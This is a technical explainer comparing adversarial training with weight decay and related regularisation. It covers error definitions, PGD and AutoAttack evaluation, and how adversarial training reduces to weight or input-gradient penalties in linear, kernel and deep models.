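# Generalisation error under adversarial training and under standard regularisation, and what it means for performance-critical deployment

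## What is being compared, and which errors count?

Adversarial training and standard regularisation are two ways of fitting a machine-learning model so that it does well on new inputs. In adversarial training, the developer alters each training input, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) as much as possible, and fits the model to the altered inputs. Standard regularisation is any restraint on fitting that does not use adversarially altered inputs, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping. Most of the relevant experiments come from image classification, where an input is a grid of pixel values and an error is a wrong label.

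The choice matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. A camera on a car will collect dirt and lose pixels, and a medical device will receive scans from machines its makers never tried. The makers cannot list these alterations in advance. They can train on the alterations they know how to describe and hope the benefit carries over to others, or they can regularise the model in general and hope a simpler fit is also more robust. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) posed roughly this question in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, with autonomous driving and medical devices as their examples. To answer it, we need to be clear about which errors we are counting, because a method can lower one kind of error while raising another.

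### Level and gap

Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. Test error is the same share for examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A large gap usually indicates overfitting, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* defines as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. The textbook uses "regularisation" as a general term for techniques that combat overfitting.

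"Generalization error" has two common meanings, which can rank models in opposite orders. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines it as the absolute difference between the average loss on the training set and the expected loss on new data. Many other writers use the term for the error on new data itself. Suppose model A has 0% training error and 5% test error, while model B has 10% and 12%. By the first definition B generalises better, because the difference is 2 points for B and 5 for A. But A mislabels fewer new inputs, so it is the better model to rely on.

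With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every input the same label is wrong on 90% of the training data and 90% of the test data, so its generalisation gap is zero. No attack can change its answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that small networks under adversarial training could collapse into predicting one fixed class, although ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. The gap is still worth measuring because it helps to explain why a test error is high, but a buyer cannot use it to determine which model is better.

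### The training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $L$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training minimises the loss rather than the error because the loss changes smoothly with the weights, while the error stays constant until a predicted label changes.

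Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The term $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and the developer sets the constant $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Otherwise, the penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this pull, and eventually the model is too constrained to fit even the training data. An L1 penalty replaces the squared term with $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$. It pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so many of the small ones end at exactly zero, and a linear model then ignores the corresponding inputs.

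Early stopping shortens training without changing the objective. The developer measures performance on held-out examples during training and keeps the weights that did best. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a typical recipe for small networks that classify images of clothing. Training runs for up to 75 passes over the data but stops after a set number of passes without improvement (the "patience"), which was 5 for the ordinary model and 7 for the adversarially trained ones. In both cases, improvement meant higher accuracy on unaltered images. Using accuracy under attack instead might have led to different weights being kept. The choice can matter because of robust overfitting, the name Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* to a late rise in robust test error while robust training error keeps falling. Standard regularisation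 also includes dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, and ordinary data augmentation, such as random crops and flips.

Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside the minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change $\delta$ that the developer allows. The inner maximum finds the change to each input that increases the loss most under the current weights. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. The new weights have new worst cases, so the two steps alternate throughout training. If $\Delta$ contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

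Mądry and colleagues justify this alternation with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst input is a valid direction in which to improve the weights. They concede that the theorem's assumptions don't hold, because their networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Their evidence that the alternation still works is that the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily during training.

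Adversarial training requires the developer to specify $\Delta$, a description of what might happen to an input, whereas weight decay requires only a single number, $\lambda$, which carries no such information. The two can be combined by adding the weight penalty to the adversarial objective. Durgule combined adversarial training with early stopping, and also gave equal weight to the losses on attacked and clean images. The comparison is therefore between two components of training more than between two separate groups of models, and if an experiment changes both components at once, we cannot tell which one caused a difference in the results.

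### Perturbation sets and the PGD step

Developers usually define $\Delta$ by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius $\epsilon$ that the size may not exceed. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values have changed. Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how far a perturbation of limited size can move a linear model's output. L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

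Digital images store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, which programs commonly rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every value change by up to 8 levels in either direction. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses this radius for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet's larger images and has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for L2 perturbations of radius 0.5.

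A change that is small in one norm can be large in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8/255 stays within the usual L-infinity radius, but the change has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 radius. Turning five black pixels white changes only fifteen values, so the L0 count is low, but the largest single change is 1, roughly thirty-two times the L-infinity radius. A few dead pixels on a sensor, an example that Galloway and colleagues use, cause this kind of change. Training on L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 does not expose a model to such changes.

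To search an L-infinity set for a damaging change, the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Taking the sign discards the magnitude, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Programs also clip the result to the legal pixel range. The weights stay fixed throughout.

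For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 levels inside a radius of 8. A pixel value that starts at 100 and whose gradient always points upwards goes to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where the projection holds it. In practice, the attack starts from a random point inside the set. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full length $\epsilon$. The seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient calculations before each weight update, so training with it takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, while weight decay adds almost none.

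### Why a weak attack understates robust error

Robust error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong after the worst perturbation an attack finds within a stated perturbation set. If PGD finds a perturbation that changes a correct answer, the model has failed on that input, but if it finds none, a damaging perturbation may still exist in the set, and a better search might find it. Measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on true robust error, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

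The rows below show the size of the effect for a single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. Every attack stays within a radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| FGSM (one step) | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 54.2% |

Adding more steps does not fully solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of that loss almost vanishes, and computer arithmetic may round it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying a model's raw outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

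Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed group of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth searches at random and uses no gradients. An input counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the group on 49 published models. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten points. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% against the full group.

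AutoAttack is still the accepted test, as Bunzel confirms, but its figures are lower bounds too, because *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points to later single attacks that outperform such combinations. Researchers also shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks and cut the steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. This has little effect on comparisons between models that all face the same shortened test, but it somewhat distorts comparisons with the leaderboard.

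Only a mathematical proof can bound robust error from above. Croce and Hein give both a lower and an upper bound for one network that classifies handwritten digits. At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, AutoAttack found errors on 6.04% of the test images, and a proof showed that the robust error was at most 6.68%. Bounds this tight are hard to prove for large networks, so most robust errors in the literature have no proven upper bound.

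### Clean, robust and unseen

Three test errors matter for the comparison. Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets wrong. Robust error on the trained perturbation set uses the same norm and radius as adversarial training did; for a model without adversarial training, one measures it on the set its rival trained on. Error on unseen perturbations covers changes of a kind or size that training did not include. In symbols, with $f$ for the model's chosen label,

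$$E_{\text{clean}} = P\big[f(x)\neq y\big], \qquad E_{\text{rob}}(\Delta) = P\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in\Delta\big],$$

and the unseen error is $E_{\text{rob}}(\Delta')$ for some other set $\Delta'$. Where no adversary is at work, as with fog or a change of scanner, it is simply the error rate on the altered inputs as they arrive.

By definition, true robust error is never below clean error, because "no change" is always an allowed perturbation, and it cannot fall when the radius grows. Robust error at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 has no such fixed relation to the error after five arbitrary pixel changes, because neither set of perturbations contains the other. Unseen error also has a separate value for each $\Delta'$ tested, and $\Delta'$ can be as simple as a slightly larger radius. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3 kept about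 89% accuracy at that radius against their strongest attack, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger radii.

Bunzel observes that papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy and accuracy under a standard attack. Neither measures this third error, which includes mistakes caused by a dirty lens. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, the two accuracies are 93.6% and 75.28%, so its clean error is 6.4% and its robust error is 24.72%.

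The claim that a method "improves generalisation" is incomplete unless it specifies which error is meant. It might mean a lower clean error, a lower robust error, a lower error on some unseen perturbation, or a smaller gap between training and test error for any of these. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, measures robust generalisation as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, and treats a smaller difference as better. This is a reasonable measure of overfitting to attacked inputs, but a method could reduce the difference just by lowering robust accuracy on the training set, without classifying any test input better than before.

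## When does adversarial training amount to a penalty on the weights?

For a linear model, adversarial training is very close to a weight penalty, even though it alters the data and weight decay penalises large weights directly. This is because the worst perturbation has an exact formula that contains a norm of the weights. How close the two are depends on the loss, the perturbation radius and the model.

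### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, computes $w^\top x+b$ and predicts its sign. Its margin on an example is $m=y(w^\top x+b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$, so the adversary chooses the $\delta$ that makes this term as negative as possible.

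Under an L-infinity limit, the adversary can move every input value by up to $\epsilon$, and moving one value leaves no less room for the others. The best attack therefore moves each value by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, $\delta_j=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Each value takes $\epsilon|w_j|$ off the margin, and together they take off $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Under an L2 limit all the values share one allowance. The best attack spends it by moving the input straight at the decision boundary, which takes off $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. For any norm, the reduction is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights:

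$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; y\big(w^\top (x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; m-\epsilon\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta$$

The training loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at the reduced margin, $m-\epsilon\|w\|_*$. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, adversarial training minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\|w\|_*)})$. This expression is exact, and a single FGSM step finds the worst L-infinity perturbation. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers convex losses for classification and regression.

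Suppose the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the L-infinity radius is 0.25. For an example labelled +1, the worst perturbation is (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25). It lowers the margin by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, which is 0.25 times the weights' L1 norm, 3.5. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss from an ordinary L1 penalty of the same size, added outside the logistic function.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Adversarial loss | Logistic loss plus 0.875 |
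|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.878 | 5.882 |
| 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.544 | 1.138 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.8753 |

On the badly misclassified example the two penalties are almost equal, because the logistic loss is nearly a straight line there and lowering the margin by 0.875 raises the loss by about 0.875. On the confident correct example the loss is nearly flat, and the same reduction raises it by only 0.0005. Unlike the outside penalty, which is the same for every example, the adversarial penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

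Goodfellow and colleagues, who made this comparison in 2015, thought the fading of the penalty might be an advantage of adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues reply that the penalty fades only on confident correct predictions, which are possible only when $\epsilon$ is small. When $\epsilon$ is large, most examples stay on the linear part of the loss curve, and for most of training the adversarial penalty behaves like one added to the loss.

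The two losses also respond differently when we double the weights and the bias. Every predicted class stays the same, but the margin rises from 1.2 to 2.4 and the reduction from 0.875 to 1.75. The adversarial loss on that example falls from 0.544 to 0.420, while the loss with the outside penalty rises from 1.138 to 1.837. If some boundary classifies every training example correctly even after the worst perturbation, the adversarial loss can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow. Adversarial training therefore affects which boundary a classifier learns but need not limit the length of the weight vector, whereas weight decay always limits it.

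### Shifting the data and scaling the loss

Galloway and colleagues summarise the contrast by saying that adversarial training translates the data and weight decay scales the loss. To see what they mean, write the model's output as $w^\top x+b=\|w\|_2\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed straight-line distance from the input to the boundary. With $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ for the logistic loss, ordinary training minimises the average of

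$$\zeta\big(\|w\|_2\; y\,d(x)\big)$$

and adversarial training with L2 perturbations minimises the average of

$$\zeta\big(\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)\big).$$

Adversarial training subtracts the radius $\epsilon$ from each example's signed distance to the boundary, as if every example had moved $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side. The same holds for L-infinity perturbations if we measure distance in that norm. In the worked example, the margins of −5, 1.2 and 8 correspond to distances of −1.43, 0.34 and 2.29, and adversarial training treats them as −1.68, 0.09 and 2.04.

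Weight decay reduces the factor $\|w\|_2$ that multiplies the distances, not the distances themselves. This doesn't move the boundary by itself, since any positive multiple of the weights and bias gives the same predictions, but it changes how much each example influences training. Suppose two examples are at distance 2 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. If $\|w\|_2=4$, their margins are 8 and −8, and the loss is about 3,000 times steeper at the misclassified example, so the next update depends almost entirely on that example. If $\|w\|_2=0.5$, the margins are 1 and −1, and the ratio is only 2.7. With small weights, the well-classified majority therefore also influences where the boundary goes. As the decay gets stronger, the boundary approaches the one that compares an input with the average example of each class. Mislabelled outliers then have little effect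 on the boundary, but the model also underfits.

A shift can go too far in a way that a change of scale can't. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the L-infinity radius is 0.5. The adversary can then turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell the classes apart. For a linear model trained with the logistic loss on two equally common classes, training breaks down even earlier. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average images of the classes. Starting from zero weights, a small step $w$ changes the average adversarial loss by

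$$-\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top w-\epsilon\|w\|_1\Big)$$

to first order. No step lowers the loss once $\epsilon$ reaches half the largest difference between the two average images at any pixel, and the best model from then on is the one with all its weights at zero.

Galloway and colleagues have a stronger worry, that a large radius could train a model to give wrong answers, because wrong answers keep the loss steep and so speed up the shrinking of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Successful training of a linear model can't end in this state, because zero weights give a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ per example, and any model whose average margin is negative has a higher average loss. It might still happen partway through training, or in a deep network, where training isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum.

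The feedback loop that Galloway and colleagues describe is more plausible. Early in training, nearly every example lies on the linear part of the loss, so the L1 term shrinks all the weights at once and drives most of them to zero. By the time examples reach the curved part, only a few nonzero weights are left, and these receive all the remaining updates. Galloway and colleagues conclude that the radius should at least shrink during training, and that strictly it should vary between examples according to their distance from the class average. The collapse to a single class that Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks may well be the same failure in deep networks.

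### Linear regression: close to ridge and Lasso

In regression the model predicts a number, and the residual $r_i=y_i-w^\top x_i$ is the amount by which it misses. A perturbation can push the prediction further off by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so the same quantity now adds to the size of each residual before squaring:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+2\epsilon\,\overline{|r|}\;\|w\|_*+\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

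Here $\overline{|r|}$ is the average absolute residual. With the weights and radius of the worked example, squared residuals of 0, 1 and 16 become 0.77, 3.52 and 23.77. The penalty grows with the residual, as it did with the size of the mistake in classification, but it stays above zero on a perfectly fitted example.

The objective above resembles those of Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, $\lambda\|w\|_1$, and ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. Since L1 is the dual of L-infinity, we should expect L-infinity adversarial training to resemble Lasso and L2 adversarial training to resemble ridge. The match is not exact because the coefficient of the middle term, $2\epsilon\overline{|r|}$, depends on how well the model fits, whereas $\lambda$ is constant.

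Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which adversarial training amounts to a penalty on the weights. Suppose that all the outcomes are positive, that every input variable averages zero over the training set, and that the fitted weights have $\|w\|_*$ no larger than the smallest value of $|y_i|/\|x_i\|$. No prediction can then exceed its outcome, so no residual is negative. Because the inputs average zero, so do the predictions, and the average residual equals the average outcome whatever the weights are. The coefficient of the norm is therefore constant, and the objective is the mean squared error plus an increasing function of the norm alone. The L-infinity solution is then also a Lasso solution for some $\lambda$. Similar reasoning connects the L2 solution with ridge, although no closed formula converts $\epsilon$ into $\lambda$.

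Outside these narrow conditions, Ribeiro and colleagues show only that the solutions are approximately the same when inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. The approximation can be very good in practice. They fitted all four methods to records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting the progress of the disease from ten variables such as age, body mass index and blood pressure. As the penalty or the radius varied, the coefficients from L-infinity adversarial training and from Lasso followed almost indistinguishable paths, and both methods set some coefficients to exactly zero.

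L2 adversarial training resembled ridge less closely. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) observed on the same data that ridge coefficients decayed slowly as the penalty grew, while all the adversarial coefficients collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

### What happens at very large and very small radii

A case with one training example, which Ribeiro and colleagues use for intuition, explains the collapse. Suppose the outcome is 1 and the input has length 1. The best weight vector is a multiple $a$ of the input, so the prediction is also $a$. Ridge minimises $(1-a)^2+\lambda a^2$, which gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$. This falls from 1 towards 0 as $\lambda$ grows, but equals neither for any positive, finite $\lambda$. Adversarial training with radius $\epsilon$ minimises $(|1-a|+\epsilon|a|)^2$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the bracket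 equals $1-(1-\epsilon)a$, which decreases with $a$ if the radius is below 1 and increases with $a$ if it is above 1. The model therefore fits the example perfectly at any radius below 1 and ignores the input at any radius above 1.

Larger datasets usually have a range of intermediate solutions, but both ends survive. Write $X$ for the matrix of training inputs and $y$ for the vector of outcomes. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all-zero weights are optimal exactly when

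$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the perturbation. With a single positive input variable and positive outcomes, the right-hand side is the average input weighted by the outcomes, so the model gives up once the adversary can move the input by about its own typical size. Lasso too reaches zero at a finite penalty. Ridge in general never does.

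At the other end, consider a model with more weights than training examples. It can usually fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the exact fit with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and Lasso approaches one with the smallest L1 norm. Adversarial training returns a minimum-norm interpolator at every radius up to a threshold,

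$$\bar\epsilon=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}, \qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1}\alpha^\top y,$$

which anyone can compute from the training data.

This follows from the expanded formula above. At an exact fit, only the term $\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$ remains. Accepting small residuals would allow smaller weights, but this would reduce the loss by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, while the residuals would increase it by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, the increase is larger. In ridge regression, small residuals add only their squares to the loss, so accepting a few lowers the total at any positive $\lambda$. Ribeiro and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with 60 examples and 200 variables. As the radius shrank, the training error of adversarial training dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted point, whereas the training errors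 of ridge and Lasso declined smoothly.

Below the threshold, adversarial training cannot be relied on to prevent overfitting, because it reproduces every training outcome exactly, noise included, and making the radius smaller still changes nothing. The result is more favourable for robustness. Under attack at radius $\epsilon$, the root-mean-square error of a linear model exceeds its clean value by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so the interpolator that minimises this norm has the smallest such bound. This requires the norm to match the attack. If we choose the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm and the attack is L-infinity, the increase in error depends on the L1 norm, which can be larger than the L2 norm by a factor of the square root of the number of variables.

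### Choosing a radius without knowing the noise

Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over Lasso. Suppose the outcomes come from a true linear model with weights $w^*$ plus a noise vector $u$. The standard error bound for Lasso requires a penalty above $3\|X^\top u\|_\infty/n$. The corresponding bound in Ribeiro and colleagues requires an L-infinity radius above

$$\epsilon^*=3\,\frac{\|X^\top u\|_\infty}{\|u\|_1}.$$

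If the noise doubles, the penalty that Lasso needs also doubles, so choosing it requires an estimate of the noise. The radius that adversarial training needs stays the same, because $u$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Noisier data leave larger residuals, which increase the coefficient $2\epsilon\overline{|r|}$ and so strengthen the penalty automatically. Under Gaussian noise with $p$ variables, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ is enough for the error bound to shrink at the same rate as the bound for a Lasso tuned with knowledge of the noise.

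The guarantee covers only predictions at the training inputs. The rule also depends on the noise $u$, which nobody observes. In a test on a dataset that links wheat genes to a physical trait, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the noise with random numbers. Adversarial training with the resulting radius did about as well as a Lasso whose penalty was chosen by a full search with five-fold cross-validation (repeated training with a different fifth of the data held out each time).

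Square-root Lasso, a variant that takes the square root of the mean squared error before adding the L1 penalty, also needs no noise estimate. It too is a form of worst-case training, but its adversary has a separate budget for each variable, spread over all the examples, rather than one for each example as in adversarial training. A penalty defined without an attack can therefore still protect against one, though perhaps not the one the developer is concerned about.

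These results have since been extended beyond linear models. Kernel methods predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Mathematically, they are linear models applied to a transformed input $\phi(x)$, which may have infinitely many entries, and a norm of the fitted function, $\|f\|$, takes the place of the norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$. The worst-case squared loss is then exactly

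$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\epsilon\|f\|\big)^2.$$

This also bounds the damage from any real change to the input that moves $\phi(x)$ by no more than $\epsilon$. Kernel ridge regression has the squared norm outside the bracket, and its best penalty depends on the ratio of noise to signal. The adversarial version achieves the same rate with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which can be set without knowing that ratio.

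The table shows their $R^2$ scores on test data from Abalone, a standard regression benchmark. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, radius 0.1 | L-infinity attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated penalty | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
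| Feature perturbations, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| L-infinity input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius matched ridge on clean data and did much better under attack. However, the comparison included no ridge model with a penalty chosen for robustness, so the result is less decisive than it looks. Surprisingly, training directly on input perturbations barely improved on ridge. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the input-perturbed problem is harder to optimise. If so, the last row reflects poor optimisation more than a flaw in the method.

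The third row shows a conflict that affects the whole comparison. The radius should shrink as data accumulate if the aim is a low clean error, but should stay roughly tied to the attack, however much data there is, if the aim is to withstand that attack. Here, tying it to the attack lowered clean $R^2$ by 0.19. Adversarial training agrees most closely with standard regularisation when the radius is a tuning constant and is not meant to describe a threat.

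### Deep networks: a penalty on the input gradient

In a deep network the output is no longer linear in the input, and the worst perturbation has no exact formula. For a very small radius we can still approximate the loss by a straight line around each input:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^\top\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$$

By the argument used for the linear classifier, the worst $\delta$ raises the right-hand side by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, then, adversarial training minimises

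$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\epsilon\,\big\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big\|_*\Big]$$

The penalty is now on the norm of the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input moves, rather than on the norm of the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a one-to-one empirical relationship between average gradient norms and vulnerability to attack, so the approximation captures a large part of what makes networks vulnerable.

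In the linear example, the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by the slope of the logistic loss. The approximation gives penalties of 0.869, 0.203 and 0.0003 at margins of −5, 1.2 and 8, where the true values are 0.871, 0.281 and 0.0005. Like the true penalty, it shrinks towards zero on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently, but it is always too low because the logistic loss curves upwards.

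*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the first-order formula to make adversarial training of kernel classifiers practical. For two classes, it replaces the slope of the loss with its largest possible value, which leaves a penalty of $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ on each example and turns a difficult problem into a convex one. For a linear model, whose gradient is $w$ everywhere, this is exactly the outside L1 penalty from the first table. The replacement gives an upper bound on the first-order loss, but the penalty no longer fades as the slope of the loss shrinks.

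Weight decay acts on the input gradient only indirectly. Galloway and colleagues analyse this for a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Without biases or normalisation, multiplying all the weights in an $l$-layer network by a constant $c$ multiplies its raw outputs by $c^l$. If the weights of a four-layer network shrink by 10%, the outputs and their gradients with respect to the input shrink to $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ of their former size. The predicted labels and the size of the perturbation needed to change them stay the same.

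So a smaller output gradient does not prove that a model is robust. As in the linear case, weight decay helps only if the flatter probabilities change the boundary that training finds, which they can do by giving correctly classified examples more weight in the loss. Adversarial training acts more directly, because the loss on a perturbed input rises whenever the boundary is too close to the original input.

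Results from kernel classifiers support this. Yadav and colleagues found that the strength of the ridge penalty had little effect on robustness except at very large values, which increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy. The kernel's smoothness and its length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar, had a clearer effect. A model's design can change its input gradient more than a penalty on its parameters does.

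### Why batch normalisation weakens the scaling argument

The argument that smaller weights give smaller outputs assumed a network without normalisation, but many image classifiers use it. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean over the current batch of training examples from the value entering a unit and divides the result by the standard deviation over that batch. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. If all the weights feeding the unit double, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the division cancels the change.

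van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, draws the consequence for weight decay. A normalised network can make its penalty as small as it likes by shrinking those weights, and the function it computes stays the same, so the penalty no longer favours simpler functions. What does change is the learning rate. A gradient step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, and the effective learning rate of plain gradient descent is $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$, where $\eta$ is the rate the developer sets. Halving the weights quadruples it. In van Laarhoven's experiments on CIFAR-10, test error stayed roughly constant across combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ with the same effective rate. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, the choice of $\lambda$ almost ceased to matter.

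Two later papers support this account. *Norm matters* (2018) reports that training without weight decay reached similar accuracy when the learning rate was adjusted to mimic the missing effect. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that the effective learning rate of a normalised network without weight decay fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data, and that the learning rate explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit for generalisation. Larger steps make training noisier, and the noise has a regularising effect. Weight decay therefore still lowers test error in these networks, but for a reason that has little to do with the scale of the loss.

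The cancellation is incomplete because the final layer usually has no normalisation after it. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that weight decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can still regularise a network when some path from them to the output has no further normalisation layer.

A year after the paper on weight decay, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation itself reduces robustness. Adding it to an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. They also tested it together with weight decay on handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers and an iterated L-infinity attack of radius 0.1. When they used batch normalisation in this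 network, they applied it to only one hidden layer.

| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | With random noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.2% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| Yes | No | 98.2% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| No | Yes | 97.6% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 90.2% | 66.2% |

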